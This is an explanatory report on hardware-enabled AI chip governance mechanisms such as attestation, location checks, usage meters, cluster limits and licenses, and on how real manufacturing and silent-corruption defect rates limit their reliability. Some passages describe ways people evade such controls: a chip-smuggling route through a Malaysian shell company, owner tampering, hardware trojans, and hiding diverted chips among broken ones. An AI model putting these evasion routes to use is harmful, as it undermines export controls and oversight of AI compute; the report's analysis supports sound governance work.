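# How reliable can hardware-enabled AI governance mechanisms be, given real error rates in chip manufacturing and supply?

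## What are hardware-enabled governance mechanisms, and how can they fail?

Hardware-enabled governance mechanisms are features in or attached to AI chips that report or limit how people use the chips, to help enforce a rule such as an export control, a treaty, a reporting law or a seller's terms of service. Proposals include chips that prove which firmware they run, chips whose replies show roughly where they are, and chips that slow down when a license runs out. Many of the building blocks already ship in commercial products, but most of the complete mechanisms do not.

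An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. This mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of the individual multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a handful. The best-known kind is the data-center GPU (graphics processing unit), which evolved from the chips that draw images in video games. The American company NVIDIA dominates the market. Developers of the largest models link many of these chips together, sometimes more than 100,000 in one system.

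Governance mechanisms target hardware because AI depends on it. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but a chip is a physical object that one party can withhold from another, and only a few companies design and make the advanced ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule on them would leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

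The immediate motive for hardware-enabled mechanisms is to curb smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and enforcement relies largely on exporters to check buyers against an official list. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who got around these checks by setting up a shell company in Malaysia, ordering 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installing them in a local data center to satisfy inspectors, and then shipping them to China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026 that he believes computers containing his company's chips are being smuggled. A feature on the chip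 could keep working after the sale, which is why Congress is considering a bill that would require location checks.

### The main types

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, firmware or state. The chip signs with a secret key stored inside it, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the statement came from that chip and that nobody altered it in transit. Attestation therefore depends on the chip's root of trust, the small part that holds its secret keys and that all its other security checks rely on.

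NVIDIA describes the sequence for its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. A program on the server collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which the GPU signs with its built-in credentials. The program sends them to an online service, which compares them with reference values that NVIDIA generated when it built the firmware. The check runs daily or on request and returns a pass or fail.

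Passing attestation means that a chip is genuine and runs the approved firmware, but it does not reveal what the customer computes. Attesting to the workload would mean proving, for example, that a training run avoided a banned dataset or included a safety test. This would rely on a trusted execution environment, an isolated zone of the processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read.

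Location verification works because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip returns it with a signature, and the server times the exchange. A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometers, because light covers 3,000 kilometers in that time and the signal has to travel there and back. Measurements from servers in several places narrow down the region. Timing gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance, because a nearby chip on a congested or indirect connection can have the same round-trip time as a distant one.

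Usage metering estimates how much computation a chip has done by counting something such as clock cycles, arithmetic operations or memory traffic. The chip signs the total, and a regulator compares it with a legal threshold. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that NVIDIA's H100 accelerator already contains such counters, but that its engineers meant them for debugging and firmware can access them. The regulator also can't tell from the total what the computation was for. Software that uses signs such as power draw and network traffic to distinguish AI training from other work has reached 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Researchers obtained that figure in clouds whose operators cooperate, and nobody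 has systematically tested the software against users who disguise their work.

Limits on linking chips are meant to restrict the size of a cluster. O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs. In a "fixed set", a group of chips can exchange data with one another at high speed but has only a slow connection to anything outside. Under an "adjustable cap", each chip checks the identity of the chips it connects to and limits how many it accepts, and a regulator can change that limit. Chips in large clusters break often enough that operators must swap them, which is awkward in a fixed set because the group must admit each replacement. Training methods that tolerate slow connections weaken both designs. Ansari cites start-ups that have pre-trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

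Licenses work as an off-switch. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, an offline license is a signed digital permit for a set amount of computation. The chip stores the issuer's public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, checks the signature on each new license, and deducts from the allowance as it works. Each license names one chip and carries a higher number than the last, so an owner cannot reuse it or move it to another chip. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down; one scheme from RAND, an American research institute, would cut it to 1% of its normal performance. Intel On Demand is a similar commercial system, in which customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of their processors.

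The most ambitious proposal, called flexHEG, moves all of this into a second processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the accelerator and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that monitors all the data and instructions going in and out. This processor could certify, for example, that a model took less than a given amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. Its firmware could also enforce rules, which the device's owner, a regulator or a group of states could have the power to change. An attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the secret keys and, optionally, disable the accelerator permanently. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but they expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

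### What already ships

Three building blocks are common in current accelerators. Secure boot checks the maker's signature on firmware before it runs. A hardware root of trust anchors that check; in the H100 it consists of keys that NVIDIA fuses into the chip at manufacture. Confidential computing encrypts and isolates data while the chip works on it. Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025, and Ansari repeated a year later, that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet extend to several GPUs at once. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the Vera Rubin system now protects a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as one unit, though a rack is still a small part of a frontier training run. AMD (2026) lists secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs among the features of its MI400 series. O'Gara and colleagues saw encrypted links as a possible basis for cluster limits, because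 whoever hands out the keys decides which chips can communicate.

Among tools already in use, Fleet Intelligence comes closest to a governance mechanism. NVIDIA announced on November 30, 2026 that it will require neoclouds (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States to use the tool, so that they can prove their chips' identity and location in government audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Customers install it themselves, and it reports on the chips without restricting them or changing anything on the machine. Attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the older H100.

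In April 2026, Ansari rated such mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. None of the on-chip types was rated currently deployable.

| Mechanism | Nearest thing in use | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation of firmware | Daily checks on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs | Near-term on existing features; requires R&D to withstand strong attackers |
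| Attestation of workload | Confidential computing across one rack | Requires R&D |
| Location verification | Fleet Intelligence | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Usage metering | Debugging counters | Requires R&D |
| Limits on linking chips | Encrypted links, without a cap | Speculative on the chip; near-term in outside equipment |
| Licenses and off-switches | Intel On Demand | Requires R&D |
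| Guarantee processor | None | Requires R&D |

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden existing features. Replacing the chips already in service would take longer.

### From design to data center

Any of these mechanisms depends on circuits, keys and settings that must arrive intact after a journey of many months through several companies.

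Engineers at a company such as NVIDIA or AMD first design the chip. They write its logic, combine it with ready-made blocks, some from outside suppliers, and turn the result into a physical layout. A design mistake goes into every copy of the chip. Companies share some parts of their designs, including security blocks. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) presents an open-source root of trust for data-center chips, a project founded by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Sharing a design brings it more reviewers, but one overlooked flaw could reach several companies' products.

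The foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan for advanced AI chips, then builds the circuits on silicon wafers layer by layer, in hundreds of steps. A speck of dust or a wire that comes out slightly too thin can damage one die (a single chip on the wafer) without harming the dies around it. Someone with access to the layout at the foundry could also alter it.

Machines then test each die by feeding it a long series of input patterns and comparing the outputs with the correct ones. No test can try every state of a chip with 80 billion transistors, so some defective chips, called test escapes, pass. Makers also disable faulty cores and sell the chip with the remaining cores active. They record these settings in fuses, tiny switches that can be set only once. They also install secret keys during manufacture, so at this stage settings can be wrong and keys can be duplicated or leaked.

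In packaging, the maker joins the processor die to stacks of memory on a connecting layer called an interposer, then tests the assembly again. Joints can crack and memory can be damaged. In board assembly, a contract manufacturer solders the package to a circuit board along with power regulators, a memory chip for firmware and hundreds of other components from many suppliers. Counterfeit parts can enter most easily at this stage because no one company makes or tests everything on the board. Boards can also be changed after they leave the factory. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for data-center use.

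Chips are distributed through server builders and resellers. Manufacturing faults rarely arise at this stage, but whole machines can go to the wrong buyer, as in the Malaysian case, and used or altered units can be resold as new. In the data center, parts age, technicians replace broken units, and firmware updates can introduce new errors. The owner also has physical access to the hardware for years.

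### Four sources of failure

Random defects arise during manufacturing or as chips age. They affect chips more or less independently, although a bad production batch can produce a cluster of them. Some stop the chip from working, which makes them easy to notice. Others cause silent data corruption, in which the chip produces a wrong result without any error signal. A usage meter with such a fault would report a false total under a valid signature.

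Substituted parts are recycled, relabeled or copied components sold as something they are not. Sellers usually do this for money and weaken the governance feature only by accident. Because these parts arrive in shipments, they cluster by supplier, and a small sample drawn only from other suppliers would miss them all.

Deliberate changes target the governance feature or the chip's security generally. They include hardware trojans, which are hidden alterations made to the circuitry during design or manufacture, and later tampering by the owner. O'Gara and colleagues stress that tampering by the owner is an unusual threat. Most chip security protects the user against outsiders, but here the user may be the attacker.

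Makers' mistakes are errors in design, firmware, keys or settings that the company accidentally introduces. They are the typical cause of common-cause failure, in which a shared flaw disables the same feature in every affected chip.

A firmware error can affect far more chips than manufacturing defects do. The industry measures defects in defective parts per million (DPM), the number of defective chips per million shipped, so 1,000 DPM is 0.1%. If a maker ships a million accelerators and the defect rate for the governance feature is 100 DPM, 100 chips have the defect. A firmware error in the same feature affects all million, and lowering the factory's defect rate would not change that.

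### Failing open, failing closed and false alarms

A control fails open when it breaks and lets everything through. If the meter in a licensed chip stops counting, the allowance never runs down and the chip works indefinitely on one license. Such failures can stay hidden for a long time because the owner loses nothing and has no reason to complain.

A control fails closed when it breaks in a way that blocks legitimate use. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could require regular firmware updates, for example every three months, and stop the accelerator if one is missed. If a memory defect kept the processor from installing an update, a compliant owner would lose use of the accelerator. An outage in an outside service could block many machines at once. Intel notes that its attestation service relies on NVIDIA's online service to check NVIDIA GPUs. If a rule stopped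 every chip without a fresh attestation, an outage in NVIDIA's service would stop honest customers' chips too.

A false alarm is a compliant chip reported as non-compliant. For example, network congestion might delay a chip's replies so much that their timing can no longer show that the chip is outside a forbidden country. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could then treat the chip as non-compliant. This makes sense if the chip has been smuggled, but it produces a false alarm if an ordinary network fault delayed a compliant chip's replies. If the rule also switches the chip off automatically, the false alarm becomes a closed failure.

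Even rare false alarms add up because the checks repeat. If 100,000 GPUs are each checked once a day, that makes 36.5 million checks a year. An illustrative rate of one false alarm per million checks would produce about 36 false alarms a year, which a small office could investigate. A rate of one per ten thousand would produce ten a day.

Spreading a security mechanism across many blocks makes it harder to defeat but adds parts that can break. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that puts up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each controlling some essential piece of logic, so an attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one. The blocks would each have fewer than 40,000 transistors and together take up about half a percent of an H100. If one block in a million failed independently in a way that blocked its logic, about 1% of chips would contain at least one such block.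 A single guarantee processor avoids the risk from many blocks but is a single point of failure.

### Two meanings of "reliable"

When failures are random, reliability is a frequency that engineers can estimate by testing a sample, and they can use it to predict how many of the next million chips will be bad. They can also calculate how much redundancy helps. If two independent checks each miss one in 100 faulty chips, together they miss one in 10,000.

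None of this applies to failures that someone causes deliberately. An attacker does not pick chips at random, and can keep trying until an attack works. A method that works on one chip may work on every chip of that design, so years of flawless performance among cooperative users are little evidence that a feature will withstand attack. The two checks in the example may also rely on the same root of trust, in which case an attacker who defeats it defeats both checks. CNAS considers on-chip mechanisms useful only if they work while people are actively trying to get around them. It adds that makers do not typically design the commercial versions to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access.

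How much tamper resistance a chip needs depends on who the attacker is. CNAS distinguishes users who would spend little and fear discovery, users who would spend heavily but still want to avoid being caught, and users who would spend heavily and do not care who knows. A chip that shows traces of tampering may be enough to deter the first two groups, provided that somebody inspects it. Ansari argues that governance hardware in general should be held to this standard of tamper evidence, modeled on nuclear inspections, rather than to absolute tamper-proofing.

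Random defects can also make deliberate evasion easier. A large buyer who knows that 100 DPM of chips have a broken limit can look for them, and would find about ten in 100,000 chips. This hardly matters for licenses, since every other chip still needs one. But it could matter a good deal for cluster limits, because O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices might be enough to connect clusters that the rule is meant to keep apart.

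Ordinary breakdowns can also hide smuggling. If 1% of 100,000 monitored chips broke in a year and stopped reporting, a smuggler who diverted another 100 would raise the number of chips not reporting only from 1,000 to 1,100. To tell the smuggled chips from the broken ones, officials would need to see the broken ones.

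## How many defective chips get past factory testing?

Google estimates that about 5,000 of every million processors in its data centers have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, and that about 1,000 of every million can corrupt data silently. The industry expects 100 to 500 defective chips per million, or fewer, over a chip's lifetime. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's figures, which cover every type of compute chip the company runs, including AI accelerators. Two studies from July 2026 cover only GPUs and are based on a few dozen defective units. One suggests that many defects show up only months after a chip enters service.

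### How factories test chips

Makers rely on scan tests, system-level tests and burn-in.

A scan test checks the chip's logic directly. A processor keeps its intermediate results in flip-flops, tiny memory cells between blocks of logic. Normally, nobody can set or read most of them from outside the chip, so designers add wiring that links them into chains. A test machine shifts a pattern of ones and zeros into the chains, lets the logic compute on it briefly, then shifts the result out and compares it with the correct answer. Software generates each pattern using a fault model, a simplified description of how a defect behaves. In the simplest model, one signal is stuck at 0 or 1. Makers can compute what share of a model's faults their patterns would expose.

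Real defects often behave differently from the stuck-at model, which Mitra and colleagues call grossly inaccurate. Defects whose effects depend on neither timing nor earlier inputs should be the easiest to model, but they cite an estimate that the fault models leave more than 90% of detections unexplained even for these. The test patterns therefore catch defective chips mostly by luck, and a high coverage score is weak evidence that few defective chips get through.

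A system-level test runs software on the chip, such as data compression or matrix arithmetic, and checks the output. This is closer to real use and can trigger defects that depend on the order or speed of operations. But it is hard to calculate how much of the chip a given program exercises, as Stanford computer scientist Caroline Trippel explains on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects. Several times, Google's tests seemed comprehensive because they were finding fewer and fewer defective chips, but further testing then found many more.

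Burn-in means running chips at raised voltage and temperature so that weak ones fail before they ship. It targets early-life failures, in which a chip works when new but contains a flaw that gets worse in the first weeks or months of use.

Time is the main limit on testing. Trippel says factory testing takes seconds or perhaps minutes per chip. Mitra and colleagues write that the industry often regards more than several minutes as impractical, and that system-level tests lasting hours are considered infeasible in a factory. Meta (2022) gives a longer figure of a few hours at the vendor for a server or CPU. Testing each of a million chips for one more minute would take an extra 694 days on a single test machine.

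Even a few hours of testing would cover only a tiny part of what a chip can do. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take more than 580 years. Many defects spoil only some results, so a test can miss them. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a chip that correctly multiplies 3 by 5 but returns 10 for 3 times 4. Some defects also appear only at certain combinations of voltage, temperature and clock frequency. Ten settings of each make 1,000 combinations, so running a one-minute test at all of them would take nearly 17 hours.

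Chips get more testing after they leave the factory. Dixit and colleagues at Meta report that the company that assembles the racks typically tests them for a few days to a week, and the data center then runs its own intake tests for a few hours to a couple of days. Operators used to stop there and rely on the hardware's own error reports to reveal later faults, but silent data corruption produces no such reports. In one case at Meta, a faulty processor computed 1.1 to the 53rd power as 0 instead of about 156, which caused rows to go missing from a database.

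### Google's fleet

Mitra and colleagues used data on chip replacements at Google, which often has the vendor replace a processor that fails a test, keeps crashing its machine or trips a built-in error check. They estimate that test escapes account for the replacement of 0.5% of chips, or 5,000 DPM, excluding replacements due to design bugs and faulty analog circuits. The causes are estimated because replacing a chip is cheaper than diagnosing it, and most replaced chips never get a full analysis. Some of the 5,000 may have had other faults, but the count also misses defective chips that never drew attention.

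Google ran extensive system-level tests on a subset of these chips to find out how many silently corrupt data. The rates ranged from 318 to 1,857 DPM, with a simple average of 915, across 11 computing platforms from several vendors, spanning four generations and manufacturing processes from 22 to 5 nanometers. The oldest platform had the lowest rate and the newest had 625 DPM, but these figures don't establish a trend because defects have had more time to appear on older platforms. Google's tests have also improved over the years and are still immature for some platforms. Mitra and colleagues treat all the rates as lower bounds.

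To measure how often a defective chip errs, Google added checks to thousands of AI training jobs, covering 1% of the running time. The median defective accelerator produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,100 hours (45 days). For defective CPUs running system-level tests, the median was about one every 1,200 hours. These chips err far more often than radiation disturbs a healthy one, but still too seldom for a short test to catch them reliably. If the errors were spread evenly over time, ten minutes of ordinary training work would expose the median defective accelerator about once in 6,500 attempts. Factory tests are designed to provoke errors, so they should do better, but how much better is unknown.

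For one widely used server platform, Google recorded how it caught each defective machine. Each row of the table leaves out machines that the methods above it had already found.

| How Google found the defect | Defective machines per million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests after installation, before any work | 479 | 12% |
| Tests during idle time, maintenance or repair | 1,099 | 29% |
| Crashes and other suspicious events | 1,886 | 49% |
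| Checks built into important software | 393 | 10% |

A few days of testing, far more than any factory allows, caught 12% of the defective machines. The other 88%, about 3,400 per million machines, went into service before their defects were found. A regulator who inspected machines only on arrival, with tests as good as Google's, would have missed roughly seven in eight of the defective ones.

Crashes and similar events revealed nearly half of the defective machines. One rule flags a core, the part of a processor that runs one stream of work, if the operating system keeps crashing on it. For instance, a core is suspect if it accounts for at least 80% of the machine's crashes in 30 days, with at least five crashes spread across several parts of the system software. A software bug would normally cause crashes on all cores and in the same part of the software. More than 70% of the cores the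 rule flagged were found to corrupt data silently, fewer than 10% were false alarms, and the rest remained undecided.

### Earlier counts from Alibaba and Meta

*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of more than a million CPUs at Alibaba Cloud over 32 months. The tests used 633 programs from the chips' manufacturer and found that 361 CPUs per million silently corrupted data. The manufacturer confirmed every faulty CPU. Rates for the nine chip designs ranged from 8 to 929 per million and did not fall with newer designs.

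Alibaba caught 90% of these CPUs before they entered production, which looks like the opposite of Google's experience. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two companies counted. Alibaba used the same set of tests before and after deployment and counted only what those tests could detect, so its count left out any CPU with a defect they cannot trigger. Wang and colleagues found some of these CPUs while debugging problems in live services. Google also counted machines that had crashed or failed a check in its software, and it included defects that cause crashes but no silent corruption.

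Alibaba's results from each round of testing also suggest that a chip can pass one test and still be faulty. Tests on delivery from the factory found 78 faulty CPUs per million, tests on arrival at the data center found 18, and tests after a new system installation, just before the machine entered service, found 231. Regular tests in service found another 35. Some of the CPUs had been in place since 2017 but testing began only in 2021, so older machines may have had their first test at the installation stage, which would explain part of the jump to 231.

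Dixit and colleagues put the share of Meta's devices that silently corrupt data at about one in a thousand. Earlier researchers had assumed about one in a million because they considered only the temporary errors that cosmic rays cause in healthy chips. Meta repeated the one-in-a-thousand figure in a 2025 article about AI hardware and linked the rise to the growing density of circuits in accelerators. Wang and colleagues noted that neither Meta nor Google had disclosed exact numbers at the time, perhaps for business reasons. Meta's figure is best read as an order of magnitude, and it agrees with Google's later count of devices that silently corrupt data.

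Alibaba's 361 is comparable to Google's 1,000 rather than to the 5,000, which covers all defects that escaped the factory and led to a replacement. The remaining threefold difference is no larger than the spread among chip designs within either fleet. It could also come from better detection at Google or a different mix of chips, and the published data are not enough to separate these causes.

### Counting defective GPUs

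These earlier studies mostly concern CPUs. Engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, have published the most detailed accounts of silent corruption during large-scale AI training on GPUs. The company trains large AI models on clusters of around 10,000 GPUs.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Aegis, a system that checks calculations while training runs. One method computes the sum of each row of a matrix product twice, once from the finished product and once by a shortcut from the inputs. The two sums should agree apart from rounding. If they differ too much, Aegis repeats the suspicious part in an idle moment and compares the new result with the original bit by bit. Another method checks values that training software already computes twice to save memory. Aegis takes a short fingerprint of each version and compares the fingerprints.

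Aegis found 18 incidents of silent corruption in 35 million GPU-hours and traced them to 13 faulty GPUs. Only three incidents caused a visible problem, such as an invalid number in the training statistics. The engineers found one more faulty GPU by other means, whose error occurred in a part of the model that Aegis did not cover.

Thirteen faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or about 4,000 GPU-years, is a rate of about 0.33% a year. At that rate, about 325 of every 100,000 GPUs would start silently corrupting data each year, nearly one a day. Because this estimate rests on only 13 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17% to 0.56%, assuming failures are independent.

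The rate may be too high for some purposes and too low for others. It will probably fall over time, because removing faulty GPUs leaves a healthier pool. Thirteen of the 18 incidents fell in the first half of the period. But ByteDance had already screened these GPUs with stress tests, so the count leaves out any that failed before training began. Aegis may also have missed some faults, because it checked some operations only on a sample to keep the slowdown to 0.86%.

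Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 GPUs from ByteDance's clusters that they had confirmed as defective. They do not give the total number of GPUs these came from, so the study provides no failure rate, but it does show when the faults appeared. About 25% (roughly six GPUs) surfaced during burn-in before deployment, another 25% (six) in the first two months of service, 10% (two) within six months and 40% (nine) at around one year.

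The table lists the published rates. Those for Google, Alibaba and Meta are shares of chips, while ByteDance's is per year of use, so the total it implies depends on how long the GPUs run.

| Study | Hardware | Kind of defect | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitra and colleagues | All compute chips at Google | Any that led to replacement | About 5,000 chips |
| Mitra and colleagues | 11 platforms at Google | Silent corruption | About 1,000 chips (318 to 1,857) |
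| Wang and colleagues | Over a million CPUs at Alibaba | Silent corruption | 361 chips |
| Dixit and colleagues | Devices at Meta | Silent corruption | About 1,000 devices |
| Lei and colleagues | GPUs in training at ByteDance | Silent corruption | About 3,250 per million GPU-years |

If ByteDance's rate held steady, its GPUs would exceed Google's 1,000 per million within four months of continuous use. This may mean that GPUs under heavy training loads fail more often than other processors. It may also mean that continuously checking real calculations finds defects that occasional tests miss.

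### What standard diagnostics catch

 

The figures ByteDance's engineers have published for NVIDIA's diagnostic software seem to contradict one another. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that the software detects 70% of defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues ran it on eight machines that had already corrupted data, and it found two, or 25%. Zheng and colleagues report detection rates of 30% for hardware tools, 20% for a common stress program called GPU-Burn and 37.5% for a method that searches for inputs likely to expose faults.

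The figures describe different groups of GPUs. ByteDance stress-tests all GPUs before training and rejects those that fail. The eight machines had passed that screening, so their defects were of the kind that such tests tend to miss. Lei and colleagues give this as the main reason their result is so much lower than 70%. Suppose that 100 GPUs in a delivery are defective and the diagnostics find 70. Running the same diagnostics on the remaining 30 would find few more, because they missed those 30 the first time. The 70% would then describe a first screening, and the 25% to 37.5% a repeat test of GPUs in service. This reading is plausible but unproven, because the 70% was given without a count of GPUs.

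All of these percentages are probably inflated because calculating recall requires knowing how many defective GPUs exist, and the engineers know only about the ones that some method has found. Zheng and colleagues report that their own tool, SDCHunter, found 100% of the confirmed cases, but it had helped to identify those cases. When they injected artificial errors instead, its detection rate was 91%.

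SDCHunter reruns the training job that went wrong, with the same model and data, on two groups of GPUs and looks for the first point where their results differ. Zheng and colleagues chose this approach because the defects affect only some computations. In reruns of the job that had raised the alarm, some defective GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. A test of 1,000 attempts has less than a 10% chance of detecting a GPU that fails once in 10,000 attempts. Temperature, clock speed and counts of corrected memory errors looked the same on defective and healthy GPUs.

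Methods that work on CPUs may also fail on GPUs. Meta reports that Hardware Sentinel, which looks for patterns in software crashes, outperforms its test-based methods by 41%. When Zheng and colleagues applied it to their defective GPUs, it found only 17.5% of them.

A defective chip can also pass tests temporarily. Lei and colleagues describe a GPU in which diagnostics found a memory fault. After a restart, it passed every offline test, but a month later it corrupted data again and the diagnostics found the same fault.

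Better checks would raise the counts for CPUs as well. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) worked with more than 3,000 servers that Google had quarantined as suspect or confirmed defective. Ordinary tests compare a program's final output with the right answer, so they miss errors that later steps cancel. ITHICA modifies a program to run individual instructions twice and compare the results immediately. This works even if both runs use the same faulty circuit, because most defects that escape the factory cause inconsistent errors that depend on what the processor was doing just before. In 24% of the errors that ITHICA caught on a closely studied group of servers, both results were wrong, but in different ways.

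ITHICA's checks found 89 defective servers, 39% more than the 64 found by the ordinary checks in the same programs. Six servers failed only the ordinary checks. Because ITHICA can turn any program into a test, the researchers also applied it to typical data-center software and found another 11 defective servers. The 39% figure can't be applied directly to the whole fleet, because the tested servers were already suspected of being defective. But the results do show that a widely used kind of test misses many defects even when it runs the right program on the right machine.

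The closely studied group began with 20 servers that had each failed at least one earlier test. Six of them never failed another test in the study, although the researchers tested each server in the group for more than 2,000 hours. An inspector who retested a chip after a reported failure could therefore easily conclude, wrongly, that the chip was fine.

### Manufacturing defects or wear?

Researchers disagree about why chips start to fail after months of correct operation, but Mitra and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to flaws that were present when the chip left the factory and worsened in use. They doubt that ordinary aging is the cause, because the failures usually come long before the end of a chip's expected life. When vendors analyzed a hand-picked set of returned chips, 29% failed tests they had previously passed. Vavelidou and colleagues also favor manufacturing defects.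 Their defective servers were between 6 and 81 months old, which they take as evidence that aging is not the only cause. The errors differed from server to server, which makes a shared design bug unlikely.

Zheng and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for GPUs. They argue that failures spread over a whole year point to gradual degradation instead of manufacturing defects, and that a GPU's error rate typically rises once it has begun to corrupt data. The vendor's analysis suggested that sustained heavy computation slowly changes the electrical resistance of the circuits until they make arithmetic errors. Meta also writes of "wear out", and Dixit and colleagues describe a device that ran the same computation every day and began to fail after six months.

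Neither side's evidence on timing settles whether faults are present from the start or develop later. Zheng and colleagues know when each GPU's first error was detected, which may be long after the fault arose. They report that many faults appear only with particular operations and input values, so a GPU could be defective from the start and show no error until a new model triggers the fault a year later. Vavelidou and colleagues report the servers' ages at the time of the study, so a server that is 81 months old may have developed its fault in month 80. Meta's daily experiment is stronger evidence that chips themselves change, because the computation stayed the same, but it covers only one device. The rising error rates at ByteDance also suggest that chips change.

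Part of the disagreement is about terminology. If a connection leaves the factory slightly too thin and fails after months of heavy current, Mitra and colleagues would count it as an early-life failure, while Zheng and colleagues could call it degradation. The distinction matters because longer burn-in could expose a weak connection before the chip ships, but it cannot remove wear that also affects sound chips.

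Failure rates by age would help show whether factory flaws or wear cause most failures. If factory flaws dominate, the rate should fall over time as the weak chips drop out, and if wear dominates, it should rise. Incidents fell from 13 to five in the study by Lei and colleagues, which fits the first pattern, though removing faulty GPUs would produce a drop in either case, at least for a while. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, 40% of failures came at around one year, which seems to fit the second. But that is a share of the defective GPUs, and calculating a rate would also require the number of healthy GPUs that had reached the same age. If most of ByteDance's GPUs had been in service for about a year, a cluster of failures at that age would be unsurprising.

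## What would such defects do to a governance feature?

Most factory defects would probably miss a governance feature, because the feature takes up very little of the chip. Those that hit it would usually make a compliant chip stop responding or fail its checks, which would look to a regulator much like a smuggled or altered chip. Nobody appears to have published a measured failure rate for attestation, secure boot or security processors in working data centers, so these conclusions are based on related measurements and simple arithmetic.

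### Where the defect lands

The silent-corruption rates from Google, Alibaba and ByteDance mostly describe errors in customers' calculations. A GPU with a faulty multiplier can spoil a training run and still sign a correct statement about its firmware, because other circuits usually do the signing. The rates are therefore weak evidence about how reliable attestation is. They are more relevant to usage meters, which may count operations inside the same circuits that make the errors.

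If defects fell evenly across the chip and the feature took up half a percent of it, as in Petrie's design, about 25 of Google's 5,000 defects per million chips would land in the feature. That is a rough lower estimate, because a defect elsewhere can also disable the feature if it stops the whole chip or cuts the feature off from power or communication. Factory defects therefore probably disable the feature in between 25 and 5,000 chips per million, and no published data narrow that range.

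Companies that attest their own machines have published the causes of failures but not how often they occur. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* explains that a machine in Google's data centers receives work only after it passes attestation, and that most failures come from bugs in software rollouts. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* describes a similar check for the Azure cloud, where a machine fails in the same way whether it arrived from the factory with the wrong security settings or somebody tampered with it later. If Google's experience is typical, faulty updates would cause more attestation failures than defective chips.

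### The GPU's management processor

The closest published measurements concern the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor on NVIDIA's GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, it starts up the GPU and handles management tasks that used to run on the CPU as part of the driver, the software through which a computer controls its GPU. Like many proposed governance features, the GSP is a small component next to the main arithmetic units that runs its own firmware and must answer outside requests, though it is not the chip's root of trust. A GSP error means the driver sent a request and got no reply.

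*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) counted these errors on Delta, a research supercomputer at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It followed 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 newer H100s for 146 days, both ending in March 2025, for a total of 11.7 million GPU-hours. The study took error messages from the system logs and merged identical messages from the same GPU that came within five seconds of each other.

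The A100s had 3,857 logged GSP errors and the H100s had three. Per GPU-hour, the H100s' error rate was lower by a factor of nearly 300. Meta's 54-day training run for a Llama 3 model had 419 unexpected interruptions, and GSP problems caused 17 of them, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*.

| GPUs | GPU-hours | GSP errors | GPU-hours per error |
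|---|---|---|---|
| 448 A100s on Delta | 9.6 million | 3,857 | 2,500 |
| 608 H100s on Delta | 2.1 million | 3 | 710,000 |
| 16,384 H100s training Llama 3 | 21 million | 17 | 1.2 million |

The two H100 rates are compatible. Delta's rate comes from only three errors, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of the measured one to three times as high. Meta also counted only errors that interrupted its job, while Delta's count includes every logged error.

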